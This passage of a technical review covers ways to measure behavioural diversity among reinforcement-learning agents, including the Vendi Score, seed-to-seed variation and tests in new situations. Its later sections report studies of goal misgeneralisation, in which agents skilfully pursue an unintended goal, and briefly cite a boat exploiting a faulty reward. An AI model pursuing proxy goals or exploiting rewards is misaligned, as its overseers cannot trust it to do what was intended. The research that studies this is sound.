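Tests of both properties used simulated robots that learn to reach assigned goals. When each robot had its own goal and the number of robots rose from two to eight, the average distance barely changed, from 1.51 to 1.43, while hierarchic social entropy rose from 1.51 to 5.21. When the robots split equally between two goals, the average distance fell from 1.49 with two robots to 0.81 with eight, where the formula predicts 0.85.

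For agents from separate runs, the average distance has another advantage, which Bettini and colleagues don't discuss. It estimates how far apart two newly trained agents would be, and adding runs makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. Entropy tends to rise with the number of runs, because each new run is another chance to find a rare strategy. Thirty runs would therefore tend to have higher entropy than ten, even if the agents were trained in the same way.

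The average distance between agents can also be the same for sets with different numbers of strategies. Eight agents in two tight groups of four, a distance 1 apart, have two strategies and an average distance of about 0.57. Eight agents that are all 0.57 from one another have the same average but may have eight strategies.

### The effective number of agents

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many truly different items a set contains. It needs a similarity between every two items, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. These similarities form a table K with n rows and n columns. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of K/n, which are never negative and always add up to 1. The score is

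VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If the agents fall into groups of identical agents that have nothing in common with other groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares, and the score is 2 to the power of the social entropy. The score also works when agents are only partly similar, and it doesn't require sorting them into classes. For two agents with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. With k = 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. With k = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. With k = 1, the score is 1.

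The three measures compare as follows when eight agents are divided into groups of identical members, with a distance of 1 and a similarity of 0 between groups.

| How eight agents divide | Social entropy (bits) | Average distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.86 | 4 |
| All different | 3 | 1 | 8 |

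A score of 1.46 for a 7 and 1 split may seem low to a game tester, for whom the eighth agent's route is a whole extra route. Pasarkar and Dieng's *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order q:

VS_q = exp[log(Σ λᵢ^q)/(1 − q)].

The ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) explains that low orders give rare items more weight and high orders give them less. For the 7 and 1 split, the score is 1.28 at order 2 and approaches 2 as q approaches 0. But very low orders are risky with real data, because tiny differences between agents also produce nonzero eigenvalues and start to count as strategies.

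The Vendi Score's weak point is its dependence on how similarity is defined. Most behavioural measures produce a distance d, which is commonly converted to a similarity with exp(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If two agents are 0.2 apart, ℓ = 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.02 and they count as 2.0 agents, while ℓ = 1 gives a similarity of 0.96 and they count as 1.1. A Vendi Score therefore means little unless ℓ is reported with it. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of items, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), which matters for thousands of recordings but not for thirty agents.

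A varied set of agents isn't much use if most of them can't do the task. Nguyen and Dieng's *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) includes performance in the measure, and *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) gives the formula as the Vendi Score times the average quality. It also states that the average must not be negative. Many tasks subtract a point for every step, so their returns are negative and the formula would give more diverse sets a worse score.

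Multiplying average quality by the Vendi Score doesn't stop useless agents from raising the result either. Eight identical agents that each score 100 have a quality-weighted score of 100. If a ninth agent behaves completely differently and scores 0, the average quality falls to 89, but the Vendi Score rises from 1 to 1.42, so the quality-weighted score rises to 126. As with the other measures, it is safer to exclude failed agents first.

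### Variety within one agent

The Vendi Score can also measure diversity among things other than agents. *VendiRL* (2025) applies it to the skills that an agent learns without any task reward. *Beyond Reward Maximization* (ICLR 2026) introduces the Temporal Vendi Score, which applies it to trajectories, the records of whole episodes. Its similarity measure takes the order of states into account, so the clockwise and anticlockwise patrols would no longer count as identical. In simple environments where the researchers could control the number of ways to solve the task, it ranked agents by diversity more reliably than standard measures did.

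The Temporal Vendi Score measures how varied one agent's episodes are, not how much agents from different training runs differ. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example of variety within one agent. A robot can pass a wall on the left, which is the slightly shorter route, or on the right. One policy went left in 95% of its successful attempts, an entropy of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another policy, trained on the same reward by a different method, went left in 55%, an entropy of 0.99.

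To separate variety within agents from diversity between runs, one can calculate a Vendi Score for each agent's episodes and another for all the episodes pooled. Suppose ten agents each follow a completely different route and never vary it. Each agent scores 1 and the pooled episodes score 10. If each agent instead picked one of the ten routes at random for each episode, the pooled score would still be about 10, but each agent would also score about 10 given enough episodes, so only the individual scores distinguish the two cases.

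System Neural Diversity measures diversity within a team by comparing what teammates would do given the same observation. If eleven footballers share one policy that attacks at the front of the pitch and defends at the back, the measure is zero, even though the players do different jobs. Descriptors of what each player did would show this division of labour.

Two teams from separate runs may divide the work in the same way but with different robots doing each job. In one run, robot 1 may collect red objects and robot 2 blue ones, and in the next run they may do the reverse. Comparing robot 1 with robot 1 would suggest that the runs produced completely different teams. Researchers should therefore pair each robot with its closest counterpart in the other team before measuring run-to-run diversity, unless it matters which robot has which job.

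### Choosing a measure and checking it

The right measure depends on which differences in behaviour matter for the question being studied. *VendiRL* points out that researchers usually commit to one notion of diversity, which makes results from different methods hard to compare. It helps to write down two behaviours that should count as the same and two that should count as different, then check that the measure gives the second pair the larger distance. The grid routes are such a test, and several popular measures fail it.

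If the important differences are easy to name, descriptors are usually the best choice. If they aren't, a distance between visited states is a reasonable start, provided the state leaves out irrelevant details and its variables are on comparable scales. Some irrelevant detail is tolerable. Fu and colleagues added as many random numbers to the state as it had real variables, and a version of their distance learned by a neural network still led to three distinct strategies out of four. Action-based distances suit tasks in which nearly every action has an effect, or teams whose members see similar things. All agents should be given the same set of starting positions, so that the effects of different starts aren't mistaken for differences in behaviour.

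The next step is to estimate the null level, the distance to expect when there is no real difference. Two batches of episodes from the same agent rarely give identical results. For example, if an agent passes an obstacle on the left half the time and the descriptor is its share of left passes, the shares in two batches of 10 episodes will differ by 0.18 on average. With 100 episodes per batch, the average difference falls to about 0.06. Repeating this same-agent comparison for several agents gives a range of distances that chance alone can produce. Two separately trained agents count as different only if the distance between them is clearly outside that range.

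This check doesn't work for distances computed directly from the networks' action probabilities on a fixed set of states, because the distance from any agent to itself is then exactly 0. A useful baseline for these distances is the distance between agents known to do the same job. In Bettini and colleagues' navigation task, robots with the same goal were 0.07 to 0.15 apart, while robots with different goals were 1.33 to 1.49 apart. A distance of 0.1 in that task therefore doesn't indicate a second strategy. Fu and colleagues use a similar baseline to set how different SIPO's agents must be. They train two agents without requiring diversity, measure the distance between them, and require 1.2 or 1.4 times that distance.

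The last step is to look at the agents. A table of all pairwise distances, with similar agents next to each other, shows whether a middling average comes from two tight clusters or from an even spread. Balch uses a tree diagram for this, with agents joined at a height that shows the distance between them. It also helps to watch videos of the closest pair, the most distant pair and a few pairs near the null level, preferably without knowing which is which. If the most distant pair looks the same, the measure is probably picking up something like the idle footballer. If the closest pair looks different, the measure is missing a difference that matters, and the remedy is usually a new descriptor rather than a more elaborate formula.

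## Comparing agents from repeated runs

The most direct way to find out which strategies training produces is to repeat the training with new random seeds and compare the agents. Published comparisons have measured different things, so findings that seem to conflict could both be true of the same robots. In some experiments, separately trained robots sent very different motor commands, and in others they spent almost exactly the same share of time on each foot. The results also depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

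### Setting up the comparison

All runs should share the same reward, code, settings and training length, and differ only in what the seed controls. What the seed controls varies between experiments, so it is worth recording. In experiments with language models, Hedayatian and colleagues started every agent from the same pretrained network and gave all of them the same 128 problems in each training round. This removed two sources of variation, so their agents were probably more alike than agents trained on different data would have been.

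Each trained agent then needs many evaluation episodes, because one episode can't separate an agent's habits from its luck. Suppose ten agents play 20 episodes each. One agent's scores typically have a standard deviation of 100 points, and the ten agents' averages have a standard deviation of 30. Luck alone would give the averages a standard deviation of 100/√20, or about 22. Variances add, so the real differences between agents have a standard deviation of about

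√(30² − 100²/20) = 20.

The same calculation works for a behaviour descriptor.

Researchers also have to decide whether agents should sample their actions randomly during evaluation, as they do in training, or always take their most probable action. Hedayatian and colleagues had their walking robots always take the most probable action. This reduces noise, but an agent that picks one of two routes at random would appear to use only one.

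"Similar score" also needs a definition, preferably one chosen before anyone looks at the behaviour. One possible rule is to compare only agents whose average score on the real task is within 5% of the best agent's. This band corresponds to the tolerance ε in the definition of near-optimal policies. It should be wider than the error in the averages, or agents will be included or excluded by chance.

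Scores can still vary widely after removing failed agents. Hedayatian and colleagues dropped agents that scored less than 10% of the score of the best policy found on the task, or less than 25% for Ant, a four-legged robot. If the best policy scores 10,000, the 10% cutoff keeps agents that score 2,000 and 9,000, and these may differ in skill more than in strategy.

### How many runs are enough

If a strategy arises in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, n has to be large enough that

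(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For p = 0.1 this requires 29 runs, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

| Share of runs that learn the strategy | Runs needed to see it with 95% probability | Chance that ten runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |

Only successful runs count. If a third of runs fail, 29 usable agents take about 44 runs.

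When every agent uses the same strategy, the same formula gives an upper limit on how often other strategies could arise. At 95% confidence, the limit is 26% of runs for ten agents, 45% for five and 63% for three. Seeing a strategy takes fewer runs than measuring how common it is. If 3 of 29 agents use a strategy, its true share could be from about 2% to 27%.

Extra evaluation episodes take much less compute than extra training runs, but they don't show what another run would have learned. Playing 29 episodes with one agent will probably reveal anything that agent does in a tenth of its episodes.

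### An average score that few games produce

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) showed why the two kinds of variation need separating. They trained agents on five Atari games with three standard algorithms, using ten seeds for each combination, and had every agent play 100 games. The agents trained with one of these algorithms, A2C, averaged 2,425 points in *Q\*bert*, with a standard error of only 54. Scores near that average were among the rarest, because each agent's games fell into two clusters, one below the average and one above it.

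A standard error measures how precisely the average is known, and it shrinks as the number of games grows. If the standard error of 54 points was calculated from all 1,000 games, the scores of individual games had a standard deviation of about 1,700 points (54 × √1,000). In *Breakout*, agents trained with PPO averaged 209 with a standard error of only 3, although their scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level.

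Scores in *Space Invaders* also formed two clusters, but there the clusters came from different agents. Pooling the games from all agents would hide this difference, because the scores would have two peaks in both cases. Retraining would probably produce another *Q\*bert* agent with the same two kinds of game, but it might produce a clearly better or worse *Space Invaders* agent.

Two clusters of scores don't necessarily mean two strategies. An agent that always plays the same way could produce them if many of its games end at one difficult spot and the rest continue well past it.

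Clary and colleagues also warn against choosing the best of several agents and reporting the same score used to select it. Suppose ten *Q\*bert* agents are equally good and each plays ten games. If the standard deviation is 1,700 points per game, the agent with the highest average will look about 830 points better than it is. With 100 games each, the overestimate is still about 260 points. Scoring the chosen agent on a new set of games removes this bias.

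### Different motor commands

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, swimming and running. They used the tasks' built-in rewards, some of which are dense and hand-designed, such as the reward for forward speed in the running task *cheetah_run*, while others are closer to sparse. They trained ten agents per task with each of two algorithms and recorded 20 episodes per agent. Returns were high with both algorithms, but the policies differed greatly.

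They measured the KL divergence between two agents' action distributions, averaged over both directions and over states the ten agents had visited. Their method for making runs more alike reduced this divergence by a factor of about 100, to around 1 at the strictest setting, so the ordinary agents must have averaged around 100. If two agents' outputs to a single motor have the same standard deviation σ, a divergence of 100 means that their average outputs are 14σ apart.

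Part of this divergence may have no effect on the robot. Hussing and colleagues calculated it from the policy's raw output, before the tanh function squeezes that output into a motor command between −1 and 1. Raw outputs of 3 and 5 become nearly identical commands of 0.995 and 0.9999. Yet the divergence between two raw output distributions centred on 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, is 50.

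However, the method for making runs alike also reduced the distance between the agents' actions at each step of an episode, which suggests that ordinary agents really did send different commands. This measure can also exaggerate differences, because two robots with the same gait but half a stride apart would send different commands at almost every step.

Differences in skill may also have contributed to the divergence, which covers all pairs of agents, whatever they scored. Hussing and colleagues summarised returns with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so a few poor agents would hardly lower it. In *hopper_hop*, where a one-legged robot has to hop, returns differed widely between runs with the ordinary algorithm, so some of the divergence in that task is probably between agents that hop well and agents that hop badly.

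The clearest evidence of different behaviour comes from *cheetah_run*. The researchers placed agents from three runs in the same starting position and watched the first 25 steps. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. Twenty-five steps are too few to tell whether the three gaits later became the same.

### Nearly identical foot contacts

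Hedayatian and colleagues measured behaviour much more coarsely. As a baseline for their own method, RePPO, they trained sets of ordinary PPO agents that differed only in their seeds. For each of four walking and running robots, they trained five sets of 32 agents on the default rewards, which are dense, designed by hand and given mainly for moving forward. They calculated each set's Vendi Score from the share of time each foot touched the ground. They did the same for four Atari games, with eight agents per set and descriptors suited to each game.

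| Task | Reward in training | Vendi Score | Average score compared with the best agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Dense | 1.04 | 90% |
| Ant | Dense | 1.10 | 85% |
| Walker2D | Dense | 1.15 | 81% |
| Humanoid | Dense | 1.28 | 78% |
| *Seaquest* | Game points, clipped | 1.50 | 77% |
| *Boxing* | Game points, clipped | 1.72 | 97% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Game points, clipped | 2.30 | 81% |
| *Asterix* | Game points, clipped | 2.46 | 88% |

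The walking robots' Vendi Scores are close to the minimum of 1. For comparison, a set of agents would score 1.04 if half of them kept one foot on the ground 50% of the time, the other half did so 56% of the time, and they didn't differ in any other way. If the second half did so 69% of the time, the set would score 1.28.

The agents' returns varied more than one would expect from their foot contacts. The average Humanoid agent scored 22% less than the best one. Returns in Ant are also harder to interpret, because an agent earns a bonus for surviving even if it stands still. On average, only 18 of the 32 Ant agents passed the filter that removes failed agents, so the score of 1.10 covers little more than half of the runs.

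HalfCheetah and *cheetah_run* both require a flat, two-legged cheetah to run, yet one experiment found almost no variety and the other found three ways to start. The results are compatible because 25 steps make up only 2.5% of a full 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode. If one agent kept a foot on the ground throughout those steps and another kept it in the air, their contact shares would differ by 2.5 percentage points. If agents were split evenly between these two behaviours, the Vendi Score would be about 1.01.

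Whether three different starts count as three strategies depends on the purpose of the comparison. The differences hardly matter if the robot only needs to cover a long distance quickly, but they would matter if someone were standing next to it.

### Mirror images and a missed strategy

The Atari agents trained on a clipped reward, which counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size. In *Asterix* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, separate runs produced clearly different agents, but they differed mostly along one dimension. *Asterix* agents differed in how far to the left or right they played, and *Ms. Pac-Man* agents in which side of the maze they cleared first. Hedayatian and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the games, which makes left and right equally rewarding. The top and bottom of the *Ms. Pac-Man* maze are not interchangeable, because the player starts near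 the bottom. All the agents the researchers examined cleared the bottom first.

In *Boxing*, agents kept the same distance from the opponent and mostly fought at one of two heights. Their average score was within 3% of the best agent's, so this is a fairly clear example of agents behaving differently but scoring similarly.

The results were more uniform in *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine. All 40 agents patrolled near the sea floor, which implies, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of such runs would learn to stay elsewhere. RePPO, which pushes agents to behave differently, found a better-scoring strategy. It produced agents that worked just below the surface, and in four of its five sets the best of these outscored all 40.

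The scores are not enough to conclude that ordinary training missed the best strategy for its reward, because the researchers compared agents by game points, whereas the agents had trained on clipped points. A strategy that collects fewer but larger rewards can earn more game points but fewer clipped points. The researchers would also need to score both kinds of agent by clipped points to test this.

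The Vendi Scores for walking and for Atari are also hard to compare. The position descriptors in *Boxing*, *Asterix* and *Seaquest* are scaled to the range that competent agents reach, while the foot-contact scale for walking runs from never touching the ground to always touching it, and good runners may use only a small part of that range. The same variety among competent agents would therefore tend to give a higher score in the Atari games than in walking.

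### Passing routes in football

The football experiments by Fu and colleagues come closest to using a shaped reward in the strict sense. All players on a team shared a reward for scoring and an extra reward at checkpoints for moving the ball towards the goal. Each run trained a whole team, so comparing runs measures differences between teams, not differences between players within a team.

The researchers trained three sets of four teams with an ordinary policy gradient method, counted the distinct passing routes in each set, and averaged the counts.

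| Scenario | Distinct routes per four runs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 2.7 | 92% |
| Corner kick | 2.0 | 71% |
| Counter-attack | 1.7 | 50% |

One shaped reward therefore led to several strategies, even in very small sets. The sets also differed from one another, which the averages don't show. For the corner kick, the reported standard deviation of 0.8 is possible only if the three sets had one, two and three routes. Someone who had trained only the set with one route would have concluded that the reward always led to the same play.

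Four runs also put a low ceiling on the count. If four routes were equally likely, four runs would show

4 × [1 − (3/4)⁴] = 2.7

of them on average, exactly the figure for three attackers. The same result could come from a larger number of routes, some of them rare. SIPO, the researchers' method for finding different strategies, averaged only about three routes in sets of this size, and they describe plain repetition as a strong baseline for small sets.

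These counts are uncertain for two reasons. The researchers took each route from one winning episode, so two teams with the same varied passing habits could be counted as different. Extracting routes from many episodes per team would show how often this happens. The win rates are also averages, and a team that wins half its counter-attacks may not have finished learning, so different routes may reflect different stages of training.

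### Language models with a shared starting point

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained five agents from each of two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, to solve mathematics problems. The reward was sparse, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The five agents from each model shared its fixed pretrained network, and each had its own small set of additional trained weights.

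The descriptors recorded how much of each solution was code, mathematical notation or formatted text, and how often the agent checked its work. By this measure the agents were almost identical, with Vendi Scores of 1.04 for Qwen3 and 1.03 for Granite. People who read the solutions also found them hard to tell apart. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words correctly identified which agent wrote a solution 41% of the time for Qwen3 and 53% for Granite, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers trained it on solutions to half of the problems and tested it on the other half, so the differences in wording it had learned carried over to new problems.

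The Vendi Scores are low partly because every wrong solution counted as 0 on all the descriptors. The Qwen3 agents solved about 42% of the problems. If two of them differed by 0.5 on one descriptor in their correct solutions, their overall averages would differ by only 0.21, raising their similarity from 0.78 to 0.96. The rule stops agents from gaining diversity by writing wrong answers in an unusual style, but it also makes differences between their correct solutions look smaller.

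Neither the descriptors nor the classifier shows whether the agents solved problems by different methods. Hedayatian and colleagues print some complete solutions. One problem asks in how many ways 6 girls and 2 boys can sit in a row if the boys sit together. All the Qwen3 agents shown, including those trained to differ, treated the boys as one block and multiplied 7! by 2!. For the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6, both ordinary agents shown used Heron's formula, which needs only the three sides. One of the agents trained to differ worked out the triangle's height instead, so the model was able to use another method. Measuring how often methods differ would require recording the method used in each solution, across far more than two problems.

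### When runs differ more than rewards

Variation between runs can also mislead researchers about the effect of changing the reward. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation, reason in writing and then decide whether to speak or stay silent. One reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The other added a bonus of 0.3 if a correct decision depended on the written reasoning, meaning that cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision.

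To measure this dependence after training, the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway in one test and replaced it with meaningless filler in another. If the content of the reasoning matters, keeping half of it should preserve more decisions than filler does. For the original model, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of 0.126. Three runs with each reward gave these gaps:

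| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decision plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The averages differ by 0.056, but runs with the first reward alone span 0.18. Someone who had trained only one agent with each reward would have found higher dependence with the bonus in six of the nine possible pairs, lower dependence in two, and no difference in one.

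A significance test on the test conversations would not have exposed the problem, because all six gaps were statistically significant, including the two with opposite signs under the same reward. Such a test shows that a result would probably hold for the same agent on more conversations, not that it would hold for another agent trained on the same reward. Mendi and Bent therefore treat each run as one observation, however many conversations it covers, which leaves three observations per reward.

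The training method may help explain why the runs differed so much. About 15 of every 16 groups of eight attempts gave the model nothing to learn from, because every attempt in the group earned the same reward. Each update used 16 conversations, so it relied on roughly one of them, and chance played a large part in which one.

### Algorithm, task and starting weights

The choice of algorithm can change how much agents vary. Clary and colleagues found two clusters of *Q\*bert* scores with A2C but not with the other two algorithms, so they doubt that the game itself caused the clusters. Hussing and colleagues found large divergences with both algorithms they tested, but the two algorithms are closely related. Both add a bonus for random actions to the reward, whereas most of the PPO walkers trained without one. The two cheetah experiments differed in their algorithms and simulators as well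 as in what they measured. Nobody has yet measured motor commands, foot contacts and starting movements in the same set of agents.

Agreement between separate runs is surprising only if another strategy would have scored as well, and that depends on the task. In *Asterix* an agent can play on either side without losing points, and in football a team can often reach the goal by several passing routes. A running robot may have no such choice if one pattern of foot contacts is the fastest, and the low Vendi Scores would then reflect the reward more than the training. RePPO's results for HalfCheetah suggest this. Its agents had much more varied foot contacts, with a Vendi Score of 6.02, but averaged less than half the return of ordinary agents.

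Starting weights are probably the main reason the language-model agents were so alike, though no experiment here trained the same model from different starting points. One hint is that, although the two models trained on the same problems with the same reward, every Granite agent trained without pressure to differ kept its original model's habit of guessing an answer, then reasoning in a marked block, then writing out a solution. Five more runs from Granite would probably have shown the same habit, and someone might have attributed it to the reward. Repeating the training from a different pretrained model, as well as with different seeds, helps show which habits come from the reward.

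## Testing whether equally scoring agents diverge in new situations

Two agents can earn the same score by relying on different features of their environment. Suppose two foraging robots train on a field where the bin always stands in the north-east corner. One learns to look for the bin's colour, and the other learns to head for the corner. Both make the same deliveries and earn the same shaping bonuses for approaching the bin, so training favours neither rule. Every behavioural distance between them on the training field may be zero. If someone moves the bin to the south wall, the first robot still delivers, while the second carries its objects to an empty corner. To tell such agents apart by their behaviour, a tester has to put them in situations where the features that coincided in training no longer do.

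### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The second robot is an example because it still drives well but goes to the wrong place. A robot that spun on the spot after the change would have lost its skills, which is a different kind of failure.

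Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. An agent that misgeneralises scores poorly in the new environment on the same reward it was trained on, whereas the CoastRunners boat scored highly on a faulty reward.

The formal definition of misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward, and in the other it is following a fixed rule without any goal. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small gridworld, one policy walked to where the goal used to be, and its path was about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. Another policy had memorised a single path and moved randomly elsewhere, and the calculation gave it only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger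 environments, so the main experiments relied on watching what agents did.

Those experiments used modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels.

| Game | What coincided in training | New situation | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin was always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often past the coin |
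| Maze with cheese | The cheese was always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | The goal was always both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Chests outnumbered keys, so keys were nearly always useful | Keys outnumbered chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

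All these rewards were sparse. In Keys and Chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys even though keys gave no reward. If a shaped reward had also included points for keys, the same behaviour might have scored higher, and the fault would have been in the reward. A tester needs to know the reward to tell these cases apart.

The agents behaved consistently across several seeds, so separate runs had the same fault. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that the agents learned the intended goal.

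Even parts of one agent can rely on different features. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. In CoinRun, the critic predicted a high return near the end wall whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to predict a high return at the wall.

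### When few training levels separate the goals

Training may not teach an agent the right goal even if a few levels distinguish it from the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal scores well below the best possible return for the right goal. In the cheese maze, a level is never distinguishing when the cheese is in the corner, but usually is when the cheese is elsewhere.

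Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one on all the other levels, and it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best. With α = 1%, the policy is near-optimal within a tolerance of 0.01, and training that finds only approximately optimal policies may produce it.

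The share of distinguishing levels needed for agents to learn the intended goal varies by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share, α, in three maze games. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until α reached about 10%, while about 1% was enough in the third. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a large improvement in CoinRun when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

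### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues saw agents trained with several different seeds choose the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes to find out why.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. Agents saw a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Some agents may therefore have gone to the gem because they couldn't see the line. To fix this, the researchers built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, without dead ends, and drew the objects in pure colours. This also cut a training run on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

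They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent faced the same 1,000 new levels, with two objects to choose from. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. To judge preference, they first measured how often an agent heading for the line accidentally stepped on an invisible object. This happened about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

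The first three rows of the table describe these 100 agents. The last row describes 100 new agents trained with a black background instead of the game's usual textures.

| Choice | Preferences across seeds | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference | Mostly intact |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem | Mostly intact |
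| Blue line or yellow gem | Agents preferred the gem | Some agents lost skill |
| Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference | Lower among agents that preferred red |

With 1,000 levels per agent, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Strong preferences in opposite directions must therefore come from training, where only the seed differed.

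Much of the pattern comes from the way computers store colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore use either grid to find a yellow line, for the same reward. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green grid can see both, and the line has the familiar shape, while an agent that relies on the red grid sees only the gem. An apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore depend on which grid the agent uses.

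The textures contained unequal amounts of the three colours, which may explain why the red line did worse than the green one. On a black background, the results for the two lines were much more similar. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This link accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, so something else matters too. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned both shape and colour.

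Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected 100 agents trained on a red line on black to generalise in the same way, because the line shows up in only one grid. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

To look for rare behaviour, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a random agent whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue. Searching this many measurements will turn up some oddities, and one agent in 512 gives only a rough estimate of how common an oddity is, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005% to 1.1%.

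### How earlier training shapes the choice

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. When they tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, shape generally mattered more than colour.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent even among unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

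1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the choices correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Features from an agent's first goal kept some of their value after the agent trained on a second goal. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how an early feature can also block a later one. In this version, an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values, which start at 0, and training raises the goal's value to 4. If shape values grow three times as fast as colour values, an agent trained on a red cross ends with 3 for "cross" and 1 for "red". If it then trains on a black cross, "cross" already supplies 3 of the 4 points, so training adds only 0.75 to "cross" and 0.25 to "black". An agent trained on the black cross from the start would give "black" a value of 1.

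Two agents with the same final reward and similar scores may value different things because of what they learned earlier. Brown and Young used one seed for each training history, so their experiment doesn't show how much agents with the same history would differ.

### Identical behaviour, different networks

Agents can differ internally even if they behave identically in training. In the Rashomon effect, models fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for this effect in policies that drive a simulated taxi, which has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel.

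These policies learned by imitation, not from a reward. The researchers computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks, each with a different seed, to copy its actions. They then used a model checker, a program that works through the states a policy can reach, to compare the policies exactly rather than from a sample of episodes.

The 100 policies fell into 10 classes of identical behaviour. The largest class contained 82 policies, all of which were certain to complete the five jobs. The other 18 policies sometimes or always failed.

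Networks within the class of 82 weighted their inputs differently. The amount of fuel mattered more than the taxi's horizontal position for some, and less for others. Their rankings of inputs often differed by only a place or two, which is weak evidence of an important difference. Giving five of the policies more jobs than they had trained for provided stronger evidence. The table shows each policy's probability of completing all the jobs.

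| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

No amount of testing with five jobs could have shown that policy 2 would perform best. When the five policies acted by majority vote, they always completed seven jobs but never eight.

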